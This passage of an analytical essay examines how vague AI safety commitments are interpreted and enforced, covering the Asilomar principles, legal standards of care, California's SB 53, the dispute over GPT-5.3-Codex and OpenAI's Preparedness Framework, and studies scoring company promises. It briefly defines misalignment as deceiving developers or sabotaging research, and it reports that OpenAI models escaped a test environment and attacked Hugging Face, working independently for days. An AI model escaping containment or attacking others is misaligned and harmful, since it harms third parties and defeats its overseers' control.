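Several signatories saw the difficulty at once. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Dan Weld's complaint that the principle lacked "any operational form". Since a race takes at least two sides, Weld expected each to blame the other, deny that it was racing and keep making its weapons more accurate. Bart Selman of Cornell University agreed that a race should be avoided but thought it might be much harder to determine whether it can be. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, assumed that international treaties would be necessary.

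The principle answers none of the five questions. It names an outcome, the absence of a race, without naming anyone who must act, what they must do, how much military competition is too much, any date, or any evidence. Here are four ways to fill the gaps, each of which a reasonable person could defend:

| Reading | Who must act | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| No first move | Governments | Being the first to deploy a new kind of lethal autonomous weapon |
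| No escalation | Governments | Speeding up work on these weapons to get or stay ahead of a rival |
| Treaty | Governments | Opposing a binding ban |
| No participation | AI researchers | Helping to build the weapons |

A government might deploy a new autonomous weapon before anyone else, speed up its programme whenever a rival gets close, and vote against a ban. It would then fail all three readings of Principle 18 that apply to governments. But its conduct still wouldn't be a clear violation, because the "no participation" reading puts the duty on researchers. A researcher who designs the weapon breaks only that reading. So nobody can clearly violate Principle 18, however badly they behave, while it is unsettled who the principle applies to. If the principle were only vague, the extreme cases would still be clear violations.

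The imaginary government would clearly violate the principle if everyone agreed that it was about governments, but real cases are seldom so clear. Conn reports that the Pentagon requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said the technologies were aimed at "ensuring a continued military edge over China and Russia". The request looks bad if the principle means "no escalation", but does not violate it if it means "no first move". More facts about the budget would not settle which reading is correct. A government could also act against the principle without having accepted it, since only individuals signed.

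Toby Walsh said in 2017 that an arms race among militaries was "happening today". If he was right, the outcome that should be avoided under Principle 18 had already occurred, and there was no way to tell from the text who had failed to avoid it.

The Future of Life Institute has published clearer statements on the same subject. Its 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons specified how an arms race should be stopped, saying it should be "prevented by a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In its 2018 pledge on these weapons, "we the undersigned" agree that no machine should ever decide to kill a person, so there is no question of degree to settle.

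In its later position on these weapons, the Future of Life Institute describes them as an early test of whether the world can avoid an AI arms race, and reports that 30 nations and more than 4,500 researchers have called for a binding treaty. This supports the treaty reading, but thousands of people had already signed the text, and the organiser's later preference doesn't rule out the other readings. The treaty reading also has borderline cases. If a government proposed years of talks towards a nonbinding agreement, someone would have to decide whether that counted as opposing a ban.

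### The 23 principles, coded

The table below applies the five questions to the wording of every principle on the Future of Life Institute's list. It is one person's reading, with no second coder to check it, and it follows these rules:

- **Who:** "yes" if the text names a group that must act, even a broad one such as "teams". Naming the people who benefit is not enough.
- **What:** "yes" if the text names conduct, such as funding or planning. Verbs that only describe a result, such as "benefit", "foster" or "curtail", don't count.
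- **How much:** "yes" for a number, or for a condition that has no degrees.
- **When:** "yes" for a date, a deadline or a period. An event that triggers the duty doesn't count.
- **Evidence:** "yes" if the text says what someone could inspect, or who would check.

A question mark means that the case is doubtful.

| Principle | Who | What | How much | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research goal | no | no | no | no | no |
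| 2. Research funding | no | yes | no | ? | no |
| 3. Science-policy link | ? | yes | no | no | no |
| 4. Research culture | ? | no | no | no | no |
| 5. Race avoidance | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 6. Safety | no | no | no | yes | ? |
| 7. Failure transparency | no | no | ? | no | ? |
| 8. Judicial transparency | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 9. Responsibility | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 10. Value alignment | no | no | no | yes | ? |
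| 11. Human values | no | no | no | ? | no |
| 12. Personal privacy | no | ? | ? | no | no |
| 13. Liberty and privacy | no | no | no | no | no |
| 14. Shared benefit | no | no | ? | no | no |
| 15. Shared prosperity | no | ? | no | no | no |
| 16. Human control | ? | yes | ? | no | no |
| 17. Non-subversion | no | no | no | no | no |
| 18. AI arms race | no | no | no | no | no |
| 19. Capability caution | ? | yes | no | ? | no |
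| 20. Importance | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 21. Risks | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 23. Common good | no | ? | no | no | no |
| **Clear "yes"** | **2** | **9** | **0** | **2** | **1** |
| **Doubtful** | **4** | **3** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

Only 14 of the 115 entries are a clear "yes", and nine of those are for "what". No principle has more than two, and none would have more than three even if every doubtful entry became a "yes".

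The entries for "who" are doubtful for four principles. Principle 3 names both sides of an exchange but not who should start it, and Principle 4 calls for a better culture "among" researchers without specifying who should create it. The words "humans" in Principle 16 and "we" in Principle 19 are also unclear. The entries for "what" are doubtful for three principles. Principle 12 lists what people may do with their data, so readers have to infer the duties of companies. "Shared" in Principle 15 could describe conduct or a result, and Principle 23 restricts the purpose of developing superintelligence more than the conduct of its developers.

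No principle gets a clear "yes" for "how much". Under Principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", which is a definite maximum, but nobody could calculate it. Principle 7 requires that it be possible to find out why a system caused harm. This is either possible or not, but explanations can be partial. Access to data in Principle 12 is also all-or-nothing, while control over it has degrees. Principle 16 requires people to make a choice, but they may do so merely by failing to object. Principle 21 also comes close, since it measures efforts against a risk's "expected impact", but it gives no ratio and so gets a "no".

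On timing, "accompanied" in Principle 2 suggests that the funding should arrive with the investment, and "designed and operated" in Principle 11 may cover a system's whole life. Principle 19 seems to apply only while experts lack a consensus. Principles 6, 7 and 10 use "verifiably", "ascertain" and "assured", which all require some kind of check but don't specify what to examine.

Principle 8 is the only one with a clear "yes" for evidence, because it requires an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. It is also one of the two principles that Hibbard criticised as too narrow, and that narrowness probably allowed it to be so specific. Even so, the explanation must be "satisfactory", and two auditors could disagree about whether it is.

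Principle 5 specifies who should act and what they should do, so disputes over it will mostly be about what counts as cutting corners and which standards apply. Principle 22 calls for measures without naming who must take them, though the developer is the obvious candidate, and only the word "strict" indicates how demanding those measures must be. Conduct still clearly violates either principle if it fails even the most lenient reading a reasonable person could defend.

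## Who decides what the words mean

"Reasonable care" is about as vague as "avoid corner-cutting", yet courts regularly order drivers, surgeons and landlords to pay damages for harm they caused by failing to take it. So vague wording can't fully explain why people can't settle whether a signatory kept the Asilomar principles. The principles also lack an *adjudicator*, a person or body with accepted authority to decide whether someone kept a commitment.

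### How courts apply "reasonable care"

Courts don't let defendants set their own standard. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man stacked hay near the edge of his land, ignored warnings that it could catch fire, and said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and his neighbour's cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement. The judges replied that a standard based on each person's judgement would vary as much as the length of people's feet, and asked instead what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. By the same reasoning, a court would be unlikely to accept that a developer had tested its model enough just because its own engineers were satisfied.

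Courts also consider what others in the same trade do. In March 1928 two American tugboats, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, lost barges of coal in a gale. Their crews missed the storm warnings because neither tug had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The appeal judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually good evidence of what is reasonable, but he ruled against the owner in 1932 because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An AI company could point out that its rivals test no more than it does, and a court could still conclude that the whole industry was careless.

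In 1947 Hand proposed a formula for carelessness in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. For example, a $10,000 precaution that removes a 1% chance of a $5 million loss prevents an average loss of $50,000, so a careful person would take it. The formula would help less with an AI catastrophe, because *P* is what the experts disagree about most.

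Hand concluded that the barge owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. Later judges could apply this to similar barges, and such precedents gradually turn a vague duty into many specific ones. In technical cases, such as a surgeon's choice of procedure, expert witnesses explain what competent practitioners do.

A court also has to reach a verdict, even in a borderline case that philosophers could leave undecided. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant loses unless the court finds that a breach was more likely than not. The verdict may be wrong, but it ends the dispute once the appeals run out.

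### Rules and standards

In a 1957 lecture, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people could argue about bicycles and roller skates. Hart called the plain cases the *core* of a word's meaning and the arguable ones its *penumbra*. He thought that studying the word harder won't settle a case in the penumbra, so a judge has to choose an answer by considering what the law ought to achieve.

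The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters in the core cases too. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably didn't want to keep it out.

On either view, someone has to judge. For the Asilomar principles, that can be any signatory judging their own conduct or any critic judging everyone else's.

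Lawmakers can decide what a law's words mean before anyone acts, or leave that to the courts afterwards. Louis Kaplow, an American scholar of law and economics, compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A *rule* such as "don't drive above 55 miles per hour" specifies in advance what is allowed, so a court only has to establish the facts. Under a *standard* such as "don't drive at an excessive speed", the court also has to decide what counts as excessive. Rules generally cost more to write and less to apply than standards.

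In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard but saves *a* each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than *W*/*a* cases. A rule that costs an extra $900,000 to write and saves $30,000 per case breaks even after 30 cases. Speeding is common enough to justify a rule, but in 2017 there were no cases of AI that could rapidly improve itself.

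This is another reason to have chosen a word like "strict" in 2017. But someone still has to decide later what conduct such a standard forbids, and the Asilomar organisers didn't assign anyone to do that.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three colleagues developed a way to compare such arrangements in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). They were writing about international agreements, which they graded on three scales:

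- **Obligation:** how far the commitment binds those who accept it.
- **Precision:** how exactly the wording specifies what they must do.
- **Delegation:** how much authority they have given third parties to interpret the commitment, apply it and settle disputes.

A commitment can score high on one scale and low on another. The duty of reasonable care, for example, scores low on precision, but high on obligation because it is legally binding and high on delegation because courts enforce it.

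The Asilomar principles are near the bottom of all three scales. Obligation is low because the signatories accepted no legal duty and mostly agreed to statements about what people "should" do, but it isn't zero, since someone who publicly endorses a principle can expect criticism for ignoring it. Precision is also low, even for the race avoidance principle, which at least names who should act. There is no delegation because the signatories gave nobody, not even the Future of Life Institute, the authority to interpret the text.

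Abbott and colleagues observed that when courts are scarce, the people a vague norm is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. One remedy is to write more precise norms, and another is to keep the vague wording but appoint an interpreter. If the signatories agreed to let a panel hear complaints and publish its reasons, "corner-cutting" could acquire a more definite meaning case by case, as "reasonable care" did.

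### When vagueness defeats a claim

American courts strike down a criminal law as *void for vagueness* if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets the police enforce it as they please. Cincinnati had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by". The Supreme Court struck this law down in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), both because it was vague and because it threatened freedom of assembly. Justice Potter Stewart distinguished laws that set an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from laws that set no standard at all. He put the Cincinnati law in the second group because what annoys one person may not annoy another.

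"Strict safety and control measures" probably belongs in the first group, because engineers could agree that some measures are strict and others aren't. But this might not be enough for a criminal law. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a vague criminal provision is constitutional merely because it clearly covers some conduct. This test is rightly more demanding than the one for a clear violation, because the state can imprison people who break a criminal law. Someone who breaks an Asilomar principle risks only criticism, so it is fair to judge them by the clear cases.

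*Puffery* is a company's vague boast or aspiration, and American courts generally refuse to treat it as a false statement of fact. Hewlett-Packard, for example, published a code of ethics and promoted it after a scandal. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor and his expense reports. The share price fell, and shareholders sued, arguing that the company's statements about ethics had misled them. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" and held that publishing one doesn't imply that everyone at the company always follows it.

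A company that says it is "committed to the highest standards of safety" could also argue that the statement is puffery. That argument would be much harder to make about "we tested this model for three months", which is either true or false. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones.

### How SB 53 made safety frameworks binding

California made some company promises legally enforceable with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to large AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made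 in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

SB 53 thus obliges companies to keep their commitments and has an adjudicator decide whether they did, but it lets them choose most of the wording. The table compares it with other commitments, including OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
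|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | Low | Low | None |
| Duty of reasonable care | High | Low | High: courts |
| Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy | Low | Moderate | None outside OpenAI |
| A company framework under SB 53 | High | Mostly up to the company | Moderate: courts, if the Attorney General sues |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether a model has reached a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process. This arrangement is not delegation in Abbott and colleagues' sense.

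### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

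The missing safeguards concerned *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI disputed the charge, and a spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

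The argument turned on one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework, which gives a capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards that follow. For High cyber capability the relevant wording is:

| Column | OpenAI's wording, in outline |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits important vulnerabilities automatically. |
| Risk | Cyberattacks could increase. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could undermine the company's ability to control all other risks. |
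| Safeguards | Several requirements, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". |

*Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project read the row as requiring misalignment safeguards for a model with High cyber capability before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

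In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability was enough. It said it had always meant to require both conditions and would make this clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

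The text favours Calvin's reading. "In conjunction with" appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains why it is worried. The safeguards column has its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have made autonomy a condition there too. At least one reader interpreted the framework as the Midas Project does long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, although it added "probably".

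OpenAI's reading still isn't absurd, though a court might find it strained. Like Fuller, the company can appeal to purpose. Safeguards exist to deal with risks, and the only risk in that row that clearly calls for misalignment safeguards is the one involving autonomy. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how harm could plausibly occur.

This dispute is about ambiguity, since the two readings are distinct and each is fairly clear. If both are acceptable, GPT-5.3-Codex was a clear violation only if it had long-range autonomy. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, OpenAI said that the model hadn't demonstrated this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it.

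The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI's own report described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and a US government team saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular ran.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the extra safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

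The one-condition reading would not necessarily have forced OpenAI to shelve the model. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can make to show that a misaligned model is safe enough. OpenAI could have made that claim in a formal safeguards report, with evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk. In practice, the readings therefore differ mainly in who has to prove what. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because it could not stop harm as it happened.

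Before the release, nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide what the wording of its safety framework meant. Gallagher makes this point in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, using the Midas Project's tracking of company policies. Even after the release, a court could rule under SB 53 only if the Attorney General sued. In contract disputes, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which here would be OpenAI. But a safety framework isn't an ordinary contract, so it is unclear whether a judge would do the same.

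### What followed

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no court has decided which reading is correct.

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes itself as the company's framework under SB 53 and promises "appropriate safety mitigations". It has no rule linking High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements. A critic could argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI says that both describe its practices. If that argument failed, anyone repeating the February complaint would have to show that the company's measures weren't "appropriate", which is much harder than showing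 that a specific safeguard was missing.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that the models worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's second condition seemed to hold. His question was fair, but GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model, and the attack doesn't establish that it had the same ability.

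The attack also started a new argument about wording. At the "Critical" level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it, but acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. A critic could instead rely on the framework's alternative test, which covers new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by a model given only a general goal. OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the models qualified as Critical.

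In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some internal work. The company was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

That month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to improve security and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The request came about ten days before the end of the legislative session, and legislators do not appear to have amended the law in response. OpenAI's proposal also didn't address the problem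 from February, since it wouldn't have given anyone authority to resolve an ambiguity before a release.

### Safety promises as deceptive claims

A regulator can also challenge a safety promise without SB 53, by arguing that the promise misled the public. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2014 the FTC accused Snapchat of deceiving users by promising that their messages would disappear, even though recipients could save them in several ways, and the company settled.

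In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News (October 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Axios (October 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

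These requests are consistent with a deception case, because investigators would need such documents to compare the companies' promises with their conduct. But the FTC has not publicly accused either company of a deceptive safety promise. It could also pursue the incidents as *unfair* practices, which would require proof of substantial harm to consumers but not of a false statement.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16, he announced a lawsuit against the company under California's unfair competition law. The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer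 hacking spree* (2026). A group of nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other AI developers under the same law on November 12, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

The state's case treats safety promises as claims that can deceive. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

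According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". A court could test "constant oversight" against the company's records. The state points to OpenAI's own claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Judging "strict control" would probably require expert evidence about how other laboratories contain dangerous models, and OpenAI could argue that the phrase was puffery.

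## Scoring companies against vague commitments

A lawsuit deals with one dispute at a time and can take years. Several research groups have tried to judge many companies at once by turning vague promises into *indicators*, yes-or-no questions that each stand in for part of a commitment. For example, it is much easier to score a company on whether it has joined a partnership against child abuse images than on "protecting children". But the answer to such a question may be a poor measure of whether the company kept its promise.

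Nobody appears to have scored the signatories of the Asilomar principles this way, but researchers have done so for a newer set of promises, some of which are just as vague.

### Eight promises, 30 questions

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*) and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio and to report publicly on what their models can do.

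In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 excerpts, turned each into an indicator and wrote criteria for passing it. Scoring every company on every indicator required 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met the criteria, and 0 otherwise.

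Here are some of the indicators:

| White House wording | What earned a pass | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Report "capabilities" | Public documents describe what the main model can do | 16 |
| "Protecting children" | Work with groups that fight child abuse images, or similar steps | 11 |
| "Advancing privacy" | Efforts to reduce privacy risks from language models or stored user data | 10 |
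| "Empowering trust and safety teams" | The company names such a team and shows that it has resources or authority | 2 |
| "Helping citizens understand" AI | A lasting programme to teach the public about AI | 0 |

The average company passed 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 (13%).

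The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The scoring rules explain a little of this gap, at most about 7 of the 34 points. Two indicators, each worth 3.3 percentage points, require companies to share safety information that isn't public. Outsiders can't observe this sharing, so Wang and colleagues accepted membership of the Forum as evidence of it.

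The study gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Both figures remain in the version published in a 2025 conference's proceedings. The difference seems to come from how one company, Palantir, was scored. The detailed scores give Palantir all three points for weight security because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models. With Palantir at 100%, the 16 companies average 22.9%. But the text also lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, and with Palantir at 0% the average is 16.7%, which rounds to 17%. The average therefore depends on whether a company gets credit for keeping a promise that doesn't apply to it.

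### How to pass without doing much

The same issue affected the commitment to label AI-made images and sound. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks on all four indicators because none of their main models produced either. The average score for this commitment was 92%, the highest of the eight commitments. Among companies whose main models did produce images or sound, the average was about 84%.

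Together with Palantir's three points, these automatic passes account for 35 of the 256 passes in the study. Leaving them out lowers the overall pass rate from 53% to about 50%, but weak performers' scores fall more. Inflection, a small developer, passed 11 of 30 indicators (37%). Without its four automatic passes, it passed 7 of 26 (27%).

A company could also pass by taking one constructive step. Anthropic earned the point for protecting children by reporting child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although US law already requires online services to report such images when they learn of them.

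Companies didn't lose points for conduct that worked against a commitment. Meta earned the same point for its partnerships with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A deduction would have been hard to justify, because encryption also protects users' privacy, which is another of the commitments. The scorers would have had to decide which commitment mattered more, and the White House text contains no guidance on that.

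The researchers acknowledged that they had to set a pass mark themselves because the White House hadn't. They chose what they considered the "minimum viable standard for public accountability", and ended up questioning whether commitments this general are meaningful.

A lenient pass mark makes a pass weak evidence that a company kept its promise. A fail in this study may only mean that the company published nothing clear on the subject, although failing a lenient test would normally be more telling than failing a strict one. IBM, for example, sells services that detect insider threats, but it failed the indicator on insider threats because it didn't clearly say that it used them to protect its own models. A zero for weight security also doesn't establish that a company left its weights unprotected, since it may have had a legitimate reason to withhold details that could help a thief.

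### How often the scorers agreed

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues describe this as "substantial agreement" and name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements. Another source was that some companies published much more detail than others. The whole team then discussed the 117 disputed items until it settled on a score for each.

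Two people who marked the items by tossing coins would also agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when two scorers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. To calculate it, we need to know how often each scorer gave a pass, and the study reports only the final pass rate. As an illustration, suppose both scorers passed 53% of the items. By chance, they would both pass an item 28% of the time and both fail it 22% of the time, so they would agree on about 50%:

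κ = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The scorers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If both had instead passed 70% of the items, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa would be only 0.42. On a common scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, both values count as "moderate", and "substantial" starts at 0.61. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but a kappa of about 0.5 is unimpressive for questions that researchers wrote to be decidable. The automatic passes may also have inflated the result, since it takes little judgement to see that a company has no image model.

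Some of the detailed scores were close calls. Google passed the indicator on reporting its model's limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI's report on its o1 model described several safety problems, but the company failed the same indicator because the scorers didn't consider the account comprehensive. Another pair of scorers could easily have reversed both decisions.

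If the 117 disputed items were spread evenly, each company would have about seven, together worth 24 percentage points. OpenAI leads Apple by 21 indicators, which is far too many for the disputed items to matter much. But only one indicator separates each of the top four companies from the next, so their order could easily have been different.

### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

Many developers now write their own, more detailed promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, though most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary.

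*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The scores measure how much each framework promised and how clearly, compared with what is normal in industries like aviation and nuclear power. They don't measure whether the companies kept their promises.

One assessment scored companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework received one of seven marks from 0% to 100%. It got 25% for partly addressing the criterion with little information, and 75% for covering it in substantial detail. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than wording such as "we may consider".

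Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the benchmark is ambitious. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting what others have already written.

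The order at the top depends on the weight given to each group. Anthropic leads because it scored 49% on governance, against OpenAI's 35%. Averaging only the other three groups puts OpenAI ahead, 33% to 29%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A complete definition gives both the size of the harm and its probability. For example, an operator might promise to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people below one in a million. No company stated its limit this way. xAI came fairly close on size, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear how likely such harm could be before it would consider the risk too high. Google DeepMind referred to "heightened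 risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Patrick Lin noticed the same gap in the Asilomar principle on risks, which calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". An outsider can't check whether a company's measures keep the risk low enough if the company hasn't said how much risk it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues don't report how often their scorers agreed. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the marks. Reviewers who can see the first mark may be influenced by it, so this is a weaker check than independent scoring. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 marks, with quotations, so anyone can challenge them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that finished third.

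The marks are already partly out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy it was marked on. xAI and Google DeepMind lost marks when they revised their frameworks during the study.

These scores rate what a company's framework promises, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises. A company could write a flawless framework and ignore it. xAI scored 75% for what its framework promised about reporting risks to the public. Yet Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, after promising to share evaluation results.

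### Partial credit

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has spent decades scoring another kind of loose promise, the commitments that leaders make at G7 summits. Its analysts select some of the commitments from each summit and write guidelines on what each one requires. They then look at what every member did before the next summit and give it one of three scores:

- +1 for full compliance.
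- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress.
- −1 for non-compliance, such as doing nothing or acting against the commitment's aim.

The group averages these scores and converts the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

The middle score avoids forcing half-finished work into a yes or a no, but it also makes the percentage harder to interpret. Suppose a government made ten commitments, kept four in full, started work on four and ignored two. Its average is (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2, which converts to 60%. Yes-or-no scoring could give a very different result:

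| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass only for full compliance | 40% |
| G7 scale | 60% |
| Pass for any constructive step | 80% |

The government did the same things in every row, so a score of 80% tells a reader little without the scoring rule. For several of its vaguest indicators, the White House study used a rule close to the most generous one.

Adding a score below zero for contrary conduct is useful but requires more judgement. On the G7 scale, an analyst could give Meta a 0 for child protection because its partnerships were partial compliance and its encryption worked against them. Another could give it +1 because the commitment doesn't mention encryption. The analysts' guidelines can settle such questions, but the G7 leaders never agreed to those guidelines, just as the AI companies never agreed to the 30 indicators.

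### A panel of graders

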